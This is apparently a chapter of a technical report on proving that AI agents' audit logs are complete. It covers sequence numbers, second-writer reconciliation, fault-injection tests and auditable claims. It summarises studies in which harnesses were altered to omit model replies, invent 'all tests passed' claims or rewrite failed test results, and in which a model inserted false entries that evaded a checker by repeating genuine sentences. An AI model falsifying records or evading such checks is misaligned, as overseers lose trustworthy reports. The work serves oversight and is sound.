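To tell whether a log is complete, an auditor needs evidence from outside it. Suppose the guardrail approved refunds A, B and C on Tuesday but recorded only A and B. On Wednesday it approved only A and B, and recorded both. The two logs are identical apart from the dates, so a program that reads only the log must give the same answer for both days. Whether it answers "complete" or "incomplete", it will be wrong about one of them. Zhao (2026) proves the general case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

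### What each remedy can detect

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to detect missing records. If the log contains records 9,126 and 9,128 from guardrail server 2, the auditor knows that 9,127 is missing. This works only if the server assigns the number when it makes the decision and never reuses it. In Shaw's example of the lost 450-dollar refund, numbering resumed from the last stored record after the crash, so no gap appeared.

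Auditors also can't use numbering to detect records lost from the end of a sequence, or actions that never received a number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated losses from recorded agent sessions. He estimated the true number of actions from the gaps, correcting for records missing from the end. The 95% interval contained the true number in 94% of trials when records disappeared one at a time, but almost never when they disappeared in blocks of 12 or when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording groups of agents, numbers entries separately for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. An omitted entry leaves a gap only if the action took place on one of these channels.

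A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing else to report. If each heartbeat contains the last number issued, the auditor can also detect losses at the end of a sequence. With one heartbeat a minute, a crash can still hide up to 3,000 decisions at the peak rate, but the missing heartbeat marks that minute as doubtful. A regular heartbeat doesn't prove that every kind of decision produces a record. Microsoft's Copilot log, for example, omitted file names while its other entries kept arriving.

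Counters at each stage help engineers find where records are lost. If the guardrail counts 1,000,000 decisions, the collector 999,970 and the log store 999,920, then 30 records were lost between the guardrail and the collector and 50 between the collector and the log store, unless some are still in a queue. Like the telemetry counters described earlier, these are useful only if they keep their values through a restart.

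A receipt proves to its holder that a record should exist, so a client with a receipt from Beshane's prototype, described earlier, can demand the matching record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the receipt, so that neither the agent nor its operator can forge it. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and would publish it in a public log. However, an agent that never calls a participating service produces no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an idle agent. Figuera suggests compulsory heartbeat receipts but hasn't specified them, and reports that no service has adopted the system.

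Retrieving receipts raises the same problem, because a log operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. The owner can download the whole log, query several independent logs, or ask the operator to sign a statement that the answer is complete. According to Shaw, Sharif's record format now also includes signed completeness statements. The auditor still has to test whether such a statement is true.

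A second writer is a component that keeps its own record of the same events and that the audited system does not control. For the refund agent, it could be the payment system's ledger or a gateway run by another team.

| Remedy | What an auditor can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Which numbers are missing | Losses at the end; actions that never got a number |
| Heartbeats | Silent periods; losses at the end | Decisions since the last heartbeat; faults in one kind of record |
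| Counters at each stage | How many records disappeared, and where | Which ones; losses that duplicates offset |
| Receipts | A missing record for a known request | Requests without a receipt |
| Gateway log | Requests with no decision record | Actions that bypass the gateway |
| Payment ledger | Payments with no decision record | Denials, and actions that move no money |

### The Hearsay study

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of a second writer for AI agents. The paper first appeared in September, and the latest version includes experiments from November. It concerns the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the record of the run.

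The team searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks had an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen had nothing similar. These judgements came from a language model, with files and line numbers cited, and a model from another vendor gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one.

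In the experiments, five coding harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4. Three of them also ran each task twice with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs.

To test hash chains, the team modified a harness called aider so that it wrote false records during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it recorded the model as claiming that all the tests had passed, though the model had never said so. The harness's hash chain verified on all 28 records, because it covered whatever the harness wrote.

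Another harness, SWE-agent, lost data even when unmodified. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent refused the whole reply and asked for a single call, but it recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It also omitted calls when it rejected one of their arguments. Of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 had calls missing from their records, and 37 of the 412 calls (9%) were missing overall. The refused calls never ran, so these records mostly lack attempts rather than actions. A refund log with the same fault would omit the denials an investigator needs to find someone probing the guardrail. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

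Dai and colleagues then tested whether careful reading could replace a second record. They copied 115 records, removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy, and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided the verdict.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
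| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five originals as altered. The team had refined its changes until another model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions, so readers might catch cruder changes more often.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the team asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected all 14 that contained the invented claim. It rejected 7 of the 14 that left out a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected honest records more often than those that left out a reply. A record with an omission may still read as orderly and, unlike one with an invented claim, give the reader nothing to doubt.

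The second writer's ledger drew on two sources. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and the sandbox around the harness logged every process started and every file changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger indicates an omission, and an entry found only in the record indicates an invention or a rewrite. Each record format needed its own short set of rules, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

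For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team fixed all the rules before any records existed. The comparison found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, or 64 of 66 alterations in total. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because they were SWE-agent records with missing calls. When the team compared clean records with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one, so the rules weren't simply too lenient.

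In an earlier test on 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs, the program found 109 of the changes. Its false-alarm rate in that test is less certain because it depends on which exemptions are counted. The program flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals with only the exemptions named in advance, but just one with exemptions added after the team had read the records, so the GPT-5.5 result is better evidence. In later tests on two more harnesses under the same fixed rules, the program found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean records.

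The team also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert 100 false entries without detection. The checking program caught all 65 entries with new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the sentence was in the ledger, not how many times it appeared. A one-line repair after the first 50 attempts would have caught all 50 false entries in the second round, though with some false alarms on one harness.

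In a harder case, a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the proxy copied the false result. But the sandbox had logged the test process's exit code, which exposed all 11 false results and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs. A retailer can likewise compare its decision log with the payment ledger as well as with messages to and from the model.

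The ledger proves little if the operator can rewrite it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider had its own copies of all 708 model calls, and they matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned only about three quarters of the copies. The study covers only programming tasks of up to seven minutes in one team's sandbox. It shows that comparing two records works much better than reading one, but a busy payment service might not get the same detection rate.

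### Reconciling a million requests

Suppose a gateway run by the retailer's network team passes every request from the refund agent to the guardrail. The gateway gives each request a number, which the guardrail copies into its decision record. The operation identifier alone wouldn't be enough to match requests to records, because a refund that needs human approval passes through the guardrail twice.

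For 1 December, the gateway lists 1,000,000 requests and the decision log has 1,000,180 lines. Someone who compared only the totals might conclude that the log has everything and a few duplicates. The auditor instead matches individual entries:

1. Select the gateway's requests for the day, and decision records from a few minutes before midnight to a few minutes after the next. Otherwise, a small clock difference would make some records seem to be missing.
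2. Remove duplicates by record identifier, after checking that their contents agree.
3. Match the remaining records to requests by request number.
4. List everything left over on both sides.

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Lines in the decision log | 1,000,180 |
| Duplicates | 240 |
| Distinct records | 999,940 |
| Records that match no request | 20 |
| Requests with a record | 999,920 |
| Requests without a record | 80 |

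The log has 260 surplus lines and 80 missing records, and the difference is the 180 extra lines in the raw total.

The auditor sorts the 80 requests by time and looks each one up in the payment ledger. This example assumes that all of them were for refunds.

| When, and what else is known | Requests | Paid | Not paid | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three seconds, just before guardrail server 2 restarted | 62 | 41 | 21 | Records lost in a crash |
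| Spread over the day; each resembles one of the 20 unmatched records | 11 | 6 | 5 | Damaged request numbers |
| Spread over the day; nothing similar in the log | 7 | 3 | 4 | Guardrail bypassed, or a decision that the software doesn't log |

Sequence numbers help confirm the first explanation. If the server's records jump from 9,126 to 9,189, exactly 62 are missing, so the server probably made the decisions and then lost the records. The retailer should store a gap marker and have someone review the 41 payments against the refund policy.

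The 11 requests in the second group agree with unmatched records on order number, amount and time. The auditor can link them but should label the links as probable, because a customer may request the same amount twice. Theodoro found that matching records by content, meaning what the action did, can be badly misleading. In one of his simulated settings, the interval for the number of actions contained the true value in 95% of trials with exact identifiers, but in only 40% with content matching.

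The three paid refunds in the last group are the most urgent. No server failed at the time, and no sequence number is missing. Deleting a record would have left a gap in the numbers, and renumbering the later records to close the gap would have contradicted a checkpoint. So most likely, either the refunds reached the payment system by a route that skips the guardrail, or part of the guardrail's code never writes a record. The four unpaid requests need the same technical investigation, but no money is at risk.

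Nine of the 20 unmatched records are still unexplained. They may be test traffic, forged approvals, or requests that reached the guardrail without passing through the gateway.

The auditor should also start from the payment ledger and look for a request behind each refund. A payment with neither a gateway entry nor a decision record may come from an employee or from someone using stolen credentials. Zhao gives a similar hypothetical case, where a mail gateway lists four e-mails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Determining which happened requires another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway. The refund agent should therefore have payment credentials that no person or other program uses.

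A refund with no recorded approval isn't necessarily a violation, because the log of human approvals for that hour may have been lost. In that case, the auditor can report the loss but can't conclude that nobody approved the refund. Batch operations also make it harder to match the gateway log to the ledger. If one tool call refunds 40 orders, the gateway has one entry and the ledger has 40, so the decision record has to list every order.

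### When both writers miss the same action

Reconciliation finds an action only if at least one writer recorded it. Statisticians can estimate how many actions both missed by using capture-recapture, a method developed for counting hidden populations. If *a* actions appear only in the first log, *b* only in the second and *m* in both, the estimated number in neither is

*ab* / *m*.

With the 11 probable links counted as matches, 69 requests appear only in the gateway's log, 9 only in the decision log and 999,931 in both. If the 9 are genuine requests, the estimated number missing from both logs is 69 × 9 / 999,931, or about 0.0006, so practically none seem to be missing.

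That conclusion holds only if the two logs fail independently. Suppose both send their records through the same collector, which loses every record for ten seconds while requests arrive at the peak rate. The outage removes 500 requests from both logs, but the estimate is still about 0.0006.

Theodoro tested this with real software. His test system replayed recorded agent sessions while two telemetry logs collected the actions, and he stopped both logs' relays together for 15 to 45 seconds. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. He then added a third source that didn't depend on the relays, consisting of the final state of the system and the messages it had sent. With this source, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. He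 had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems on his laptop. If all of those count as failures, the success rate is just under his 90% target, so the test doesn't establish whether the method met it.

The payment ledger could be the third source for the refund agent, but even a good third source can mislead, because the final state doesn't show an action that a later one undid. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more records of the operations that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, although it was hardly any wider. The method also gives only a number, so the auditor doesn't know which refunds are missing.

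It is more useful to reduce the chance that the gateway and guardrail logs both lose the same records. The two systems should use different disks, collectors and cloud accounts, and no single administrator should be able to change both logs. A shared logging library is a less obvious risk, since one bug could remove the same records from both. The payment ledger is often the most independent source, because the finance department already reconciles it with the bank for its own purposes.

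Some actions may reach neither writer. If the agent holds the payment credentials, it can call the payment system directly. The retailer can reduce this risk by giving the credentials only to the gateway and blocking every other network route. In the GPT-5.5 runs of the Hearsay study, the harness could reach the network only through the logging proxy, and no other connection succeeded. Actions that only read data are harder to detect, because they leave nothing in a payment ledger. If the agent might open customers' files, the database that holds them needs its own access log.

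### What investigators can recover without logs

If no second writer exists, an investigator has to work from whatever the system left behind. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible audit. An auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the policy and who was responsible, and the evidence must be protected against changes. The paper then reports how much of this survives when conventional logs are missing.

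*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for systems in which several agents write one text. Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, software slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor who has all the keys can later test which pattern best fits each part of the text.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages. In a harder test without agent names, correct attribution to an agent fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods.

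The method can't show whether an action followed a policy, and it can't repair altered records. It also works only if the operator installed it beforehand and the agents cooperate. The research group that developed the method also tested it, and the tests covered accidental damage rather than a deliberate attack on the signal. For the retailer, the method might show which of several agents wrote a message promising a refund, but not whether the guardrail allowed the payment.

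The framework also explains why recovering only some of the missing information may not settle a case. If a rule depends on a field that no surviving record contains, nobody can determine whether the agent followed the rule, however many other records exist. An investigator who recovers the amount and time of the 620-dollar refund but not the approval can't tell whether the refund was allowed.

### The cost and privacy of a second record

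To find missing decisions, the gateway only needs to record the request number, the time, the type of action, the amount and a commitment to the full request. At an assumed 200 bytes each, a million entries a day take up 200 megabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year. The ledger in the Hearsay study recorded far more and took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Without those repeats, it would have taken up 1.08 times as much space as the records. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

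Signed receipts also need little storage or processing time. Each of Figuera's takes up 467 bytes and needs about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create. A million a day would need 467 megabytes and seven and a half minutes of processing, not counting the overhead of sending them to a public log.

Privacy is a stronger reason to keep the second record small. A proxy that stores every prompt creates another full copy of customers' conversations. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim in the second record, and limiting access and retention. Even with encryption, Figuera's public log shows which service signed each receipt and a fixed reference to the agent's authorization token, so an outsider could see how often an agent uses a service.

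Both records also need to be kept long enough for an auditor to compare them. The retailer can reconcile the logs every day and keep the results, including the list of unmatched requests, for as long as it keeps the decision records.

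## Testing the log by causing failures

Daily reconciliation finds a missing record only after the refund has gone out. A builder can look for such losses earlier through fault injection, which means breaking parts of a test copy of the system and checking whether any records disappear.

### The test procedure

1. State the property and the failure it must survive. For example: "If a client received a decision, the log has exactly one record of it, with the same outcome, even after the database process crashes."
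2. Keep a list on the client's side. The program that sends the test requests gives each one an operation identifier and notes whether it received a decision, a refusal or nothing. It stores this list on a machine that the fault won't affect.
3. Inject one fault while requests keep arriving.
4. Remove the fault and let the system recover. Then stop the guardrail, so that no late record can arrive during the comparison.
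5. Compare the list with the log.
6. Repeat the test on a deliberately weakened system that is known to lose records. This is a positive control. If the comparison finds nothing missing there, the test can't detect loss, and its earlier success means nothing.

Step 5 has several possible results:

| Client's list | Records in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision received | One, with the same outcome | Correct |
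| Decision received | None | Lost record |
| Decision received | One, with a different outcome | False record |
| Refusal or no answer | None | Correct |
| Refusal or no answer | One | Acceptable, but count it |
| Any | Two or more | Duplicate |
| No such request | One | Phantom record |

The test program should send requests on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for each answer. If the database freezes for 20 seconds and eight clients each wait for an answer, the system may receive only eight requests in that time, whereas it would receive 600 on a schedule of 30 requests a second.

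The tester also has to confirm that the fault happened. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes an injected fault that silently stopped working after a code change. The measured fail-closed rate fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system was no less safe. Xu could not confirm that 500 planned faults on each of two platforms had delayed or lost a response, so he counted those trials as unknown. He then ran a new set in which the testing tool recorded each fault as it occurred.

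Whether a test reveals lost records also depends on when the fault occurs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises testers to state the claim being tested before they kill the process, and to kill it during the interval that the design is supposed to protect. With the 4-millisecond delay between answer and flush considered earlier, most crashes at random moments during the peak would show no loss. A tester can add a pause between the two steps so that every crash falls inside it. Xu injected errors at four points in the process of saving evidence, with 25 trials at each. Evidence was missing in every trial at three of the points and in none at the fourth.

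Testers should decide in advance which runs to exclude. In Theodoro's test of telemetry, an empty log file was a reason to exclude a run, but extreme loss can also cause an empty file. He therefore committed beforehand to publishing a second figure that counted every excluded run as a failure.

### The Oathpost study

Shaw's study, from November 2026, follows this procedure closely. He tested the decision point of Oathpost, software that checks agents' tool calls. It saves each decision in a PostgreSQL database before answering, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw defined a complete record by five properties:

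- **Answer recorded:** every decision a client received has exactly one record, with the same identifier and outcome.
- **Single record:** no request has more than one decision record.
- **No phantom record:** every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent.
- **Chain intact:** the sequence numbers have no gaps, and every link of the hash chain is correct.
- **Fail mode honoured:** a role that fails closed acts only after a recorded "allow", and every action by a role that fails open leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

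To test the first four properties, Shaw injected 13 types of fault and also ran the system with no fault. He repeated each condition five times, for 70 runs in total. Each run lasted 75 seconds at about 30 requests a second, and most faults lasted from the 20th second to the 40th. Half the requests came from a role for which the system enforced the policy and failed closed. The rest came from a role for which it only recorded violations and failed open.

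The clients sent 155,946 requests. They received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and 1,668 requests got no answer. The log contained every decision that the clients received, no request had two records, and there were no phantom records. All 70 chains passed three separate checks, including one by a program with no access to the database.

Each row below covers five runs and 11,139 requests. "Late" means that the decision arrived after the two-second deadline of Oathpost's client library.

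| Fault | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database stopped | 2,792 | 0 | 0 | 213 |
| Database killed | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Network cut, then restored | 2,573 | 49 | 45 | 177 |
| Network cut, then connections reset | 2,570 | 39 | 2 | 194 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
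| Database slowed by 250 ms each way | 2,508 | 103 | 56 | 251 |
| Log storage full | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point killed three times | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Policy engine killed | 2,835 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy engine frozen | 2,727 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter store killed | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| Counter store frozen | 1,636 | 0 | 0 | 1,090 |

The 287 requests with a record but no answer came mostly from slow or frozen connections. When the database froze, transactions already under way paused. When Shaw unfroze it, they finished and stored decisions for clients that had stopped waiting for an answer. When he reset the connections instead, the database cancelled most of these transactions.

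The 4,548 late answers made up 3.6% of all decisions. Nearly half came from the two counter-store faults, because each attempt to read a counter took a second to time out. A client that fails closed would have refused the action before a late answer arrived, although the log might show "allow".

In one case, the database saved a record just before it crashed, and the decision point, having received no confirmation of the save, returned a refusal. Shaw concluded from reading the code that a client retrying such a request would create a second record. His test program never sent a request twice, so the test could not have exposed this fault. A tester should therefore include retries if the real clients use them.

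### The weakened system

As a positive control, Shaw used the database setting described earlier, which confirms writes too soon. The comparison found the seven decisions that chain verification had missed. Five of the ten runs had losses, and these were exactly the five on the weakened system. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that match would be 1 in 252.

Even a positive control can miss the fault if traffic is too low. Shaw's crashes lost an average of 1.4 decisions each. If losses follow a Poisson distribution with that mean, a single crash has a 25% chance (e⁻¹·⁴) of losing nothing. At a tenth of the request rate, the mean would be 0.14, and five crashes in a row would lose nothing about half the time. The retailer should therefore run this test at the refund agent's peak rate.

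Shaw's control covered only the first property. He did not plant a duplicate or phantom record to see whether his program would find it. Arslan's experience suggests that planting errors is worthwhile. After fixing several defects in his own system, he put each one back to confirm that its new test would fail, but three tests still passed. An earlier set of simulated attacks on the log had a detection rate of 100%, but only because the attacks removed segments from the middle and never from the end.

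### Results by fail mode

To test the fifth property, Shaw needed to know which actions had run, so he had the tool itself record each execution. He sent 17,810 calls through Oathpost's client library. In each one-minute run, he killed one component after 20 seconds and restarted it 20 seconds later.

| Component killed | Fail mode | Ran with decision record only | Ran with gap marker only | Ran with both | Refused |
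|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Closed | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Open | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database | Closed | 1,984 | 0 | 0 | 199 |
| Database | Open | 1,826 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point | Closed | 1,797 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Decision point | Open | 1,729 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter store | Closed | 2,018 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| Counter store | Open | 1,924 | 0 | 65 | 0 |

Every call that ran under the role that failed closed had a recorded "allow". Every call by the role that failed open left some evidence. The 65 double records described earlier all came from the counter-store failure. Shaw did not crash the client, so the test doesn't show whether gap markers survive a client crash.

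### What zero failures means

If the 125,112 decisions were independent trials, finding no losses would give 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 3/125,112, or 0.0024%. The refund agent would then lose at most 24 records a day.

But most of those decisions were never at risk of losing their records, because a record can disappear only in the fraction of a second around a fault. Shaw therefore argues for counting faults instead of decisions. He had only five faults of most types, and 15 kills of the decision point. Suppose each crash has a probability *q* of losing at least one record. Five crashes lose nothing with probability (1 − *q*)⁵, which is above 5% for any *q* below 45%. A system that passes five crashes without a loss could still be one that loses records in two crashes out of five. Lowering the 45% limit to 1% would take 299 crashes without a loss, and the result would still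 apply only to crashes like those in the test.

The study has other limits. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, which he was also using for other work. He stopped processes but never cut the power, and he injected only one type of fault at a time. Both roles received "allow" for every decision in the 70 runs, so he didn't test whether enforced denials survive a fault. The full-storage test filled only the disk space for the log's table, while the database's write-ahead log had room elsewhere. Shaw wrote both the system and the program that evaluated it. He published the clients' lists and a second program that recalculates the results, but not the chains themselves, so an outsider can check his counts but not the hashes.

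Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that saving the record first protects against the faults tested, but weak evidence of how often a production system would lose a record.

### The cost of recording first

At 20 requests a second, saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or 45%. The median limit given earlier for one customer's log, 58.5 decisions a second, is only 17% above the refund agent's peak of 50. At about 80 requests a second, the server began refusing some of them.

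Together, four customers with separate logs and servers completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer. The retailer could divide its log into four, perhaps by region, so that each part handles about 12 decisions a second at the peak. A checkpoint would then have to cover all four parts, or someone could remove a whole part unnoticed.

A slow database is a greater danger than the normal overhead of logging. When Shaw added a 50-millisecond delay in each direction, clients received only 1.09 decisions a second, although 30 requests were arriving each second. A load test with the database on the same machine would miss this problem.

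### Other fault and load tests

Shaw also summarises a crash test of Tracekit (Ghosh, 2026), an audit log for agents. The table compares it with other tests from 2026.

| Test | Fault or load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracekit, according to Shaw | 30 forced kills in each write mode | No acknowledged records lost |
| Arslan, repeated crashes | 81,033 kills over 72 hours | No integrity violations |
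| Arslan, switch to a copy | Main process killed during writes | 1 of 40 acknowledged writes lost |
| Xu | 100 errors while saving evidence | Evidence missing in 75 trials |
| Jing | 2, 4 and 8 programs writing at once | 9.66%, 21.93% and 31.32% of records lost |
| Theodoro | Telemetry relays down for 15–45 seconds | 6.8% of actions in no log, on average |

Tracekit's developers acknowledge that killing the process can't reveal records lost because they were never flushed to disk. Shaw's weakened database did lose records when its process was killed, because PostgreSQL can briefly hold the newest ones in its own memory. To test a log that writes directly to files, the retailer needs to cut the power or simulate a power failure, as Kingsbury did with NATS.

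Arslan tested far more crashes than Shaw (81,033), but his result concerns integrity rather than completeness. When he switched to a copy, as described earlier, the new process accepted its first write after 185 milliseconds, even though a record had been lost. A log should therefore not pass a test just because it recovers quickly.

Jing's log lost records without a crash because several programs appended to one file without coordinating, which also left 12 lines damaged. In the main benchmark, which handled one request at a time, every action had a complete record. Jing then added a lock, wrote each record in a single operation and flushed it to disk. After that, no records were lost in five repetitions with up to eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines silently, so a test should count them. The refund agent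 has several guardrail servers, so a test with a single client could miss this kind of fault.

Theodoro ran a similar test on ordinary telemetry, leaving every setting at its default and killing only the relays that forwarded the data. On average, one of the two telemetry logs missed 19% of actions and the other missed 30%. Without the outage, every action appeared in at least one log. The percentages are high partly because each run lasted only about two minutes, so the outage covered much of it. Over a full day, the same outage would remove a much smaller share of the records.

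### Test decisions in live operation

A test before launch can't reveal a fault that a later update introduces. Operators can keep checking after launch by sending test decisions, often called canaries, whose correct result they already know. Grafana's *Audit data propagation latency and correctness using Loki Canary* describes a program that writes artificial lines to the log database Loki, then queries for them. dc-tec's *Audit canary missing*, a repair guide for the password and key store OpenBao, describes a test of the whole route from a scheduled request to the stored audit log. If the request doesn't appear there, engineers get an alert to check the program that writes the log, the collector and the database.

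The retailer could request a 501-dollar refund on a test order, which should return "ask a human". A program would then look for the record where an auditor would search, and check its outcome, policy version and rule results. Checking only that a record exists would miss empty fields like those at PayPal. Some tests should include a very long conversation, since large records are more likely to exceed a limit. The retailer should keep the list of test identifiers outside the guardrail so that the software can't treat these requests differently.

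Suppose the log loses a share *f* of records at random. One test decision survives with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* survive with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the log loses 0.1% of decisions, the chance that at least one of 3,000 test decisions goes missing is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Detecting a loss rate *f* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* tests, so a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

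The formula doesn't work when losses are clustered. A 20-second outage at the peak destroys 1,000 records, which is also 0.1% of the day's total. If the retailer spreads 3,000 test decisions evenly over the day, it sends one every 28.8 seconds, and the chance that one falls within the outage is 20/28.8, or 69%. For a five-second outage, the chance is 17%. If the retailer sends all 3,000 in one batch at night, it will almost certainly miss both outages. Sending one test decision every five seconds would catch any complete outage of at least that length, and would add 17,280 requests a day, or 1.7% of normal traffic.

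Losses may also affect only one kind of record. If the retailer divides 3,000 tests equally among five outcomes ("allow", "deny", "ask a human", error and timeout), each outcome gets 600. The tests then have a 45% chance of detecting a defect that loses 0.1% of denial records and no others. If the defect loses every denial record, the first test of a denial will reveal it.

### Alerts and drills

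An alert on missing sequence numbers covers every real decision as well as the test ones. It shouldn't go off immediately, because record 9,128 may arrive while the guardrail is still retrying 9,127. The monitoring program can first mark 9,127 as late, then as lost if it's still missing when the server reports an empty disk buffer.

Such alerts need the heartbeats described earlier, because a gap appears only when a later record arrives. In Theodoro's test, an estimate based on gaps was too low by an average of 21 actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions, even with a correction for losses at the end.

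After a repair, engineers should confirm that records are arriving again. dc-tec's *Audit log stream missing* tells them to send a permitted request that touches nothing sensitive, check that new entries appear, and make sure the count of failed log writes has stopped rising.

A drill repeats the fault test on a schedule, with the same client-side list. The retailer might kill the database, fill the log's disk, cut the connection to the log store and switch to a standby server. It should run the drill at peak load, because Cloudflare's untested failsafe collapsed under a volume it had never handled. It should also run one after every major update, since two of the gaps Datadog found in Copilot Studio came back after Microsoft fixed them.

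The retailer should run most drills on a test copy, because killing the production database for 20 seconds would delay about 230 requests at the average rate and 1,000 at the peak. But a copy may have different disks, time limits or network distances, so the retailer should also run a few small drills on the real system. For example, it could restart one guardrail server during a quiet hour, with engineers ready to stop the test.

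## Requirements for an auditable record, and how to check them

Auditors examine a log to check a claim, such as "every refund above 500 dollars passed the guardrail". Even if no records have been lost, the log may not settle this claim, because the claim doesn't specify which rules applied, which period it covers or whose records count. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026), Zhao sets out what a claim needs before anyone can check it.

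### Four elements and three verdicts

A claim is auditable if it specifies four things before the auditor reaches a verdict:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule, which links the evidence to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of these. Zhao adapted the idea from professional auditing. Before accepting an engagement under the international standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Setting the rule in advance also stops a retailer from redefining "passed" after seeing which refunds lack a record.

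Auditors need to name the writers because readers are poor at judging where evidence comes from. Dai and colleagues had three models label the passages they cited. All three overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

If the claim is that every action in scope met a policy, the auditor can return one of three verdicts:

- Supported: evidence shows that the records cover every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
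- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one genuine action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- Undecidable: the evidence establishes neither. The auditor then names the missing record.

### The e-mail case

Zhao applies the method to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires the firm's authorization server to issue a permission, called a grant, that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent.

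The new claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out e-mails without attachments, and one grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao defends such batches because people who must approve every action separately may start approving automatically.

The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. Zhao considers five situations:

| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
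|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | March claim undecidable | A configuration doesn't show which e-mails the agent sent |
| All three logs agree on recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant first | This e-mail met the policy | Three separate writers recorded matching facts |
| The gateway delivered an e-mail; the agent logged a click in its chat window; the server's complete log has no grant | March claim contradicted | A click in the agent's interface isn't a grant |
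| The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This e-mail undecidable | A grant may have existed |
| The gateway lists four e-mails, but the agent's signed log has three | Fourth e-mail undecidable | Someone else may have used the agent's account |

The third situation alone contradicts the March claim, even if other records are missing. Without it, the claim would still be unsupported until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant. None of the logs shows what the person who clicked understood or who is legally responsible.

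### Why self-written records can't prove completeness

The earlier two-day refund example is a simple case of Zhao's proof. A world here means one possible history of the period, together with its records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. If two worlds contain the same records but the claim is true in only one, a sound rule has to return "undecidable" in both.

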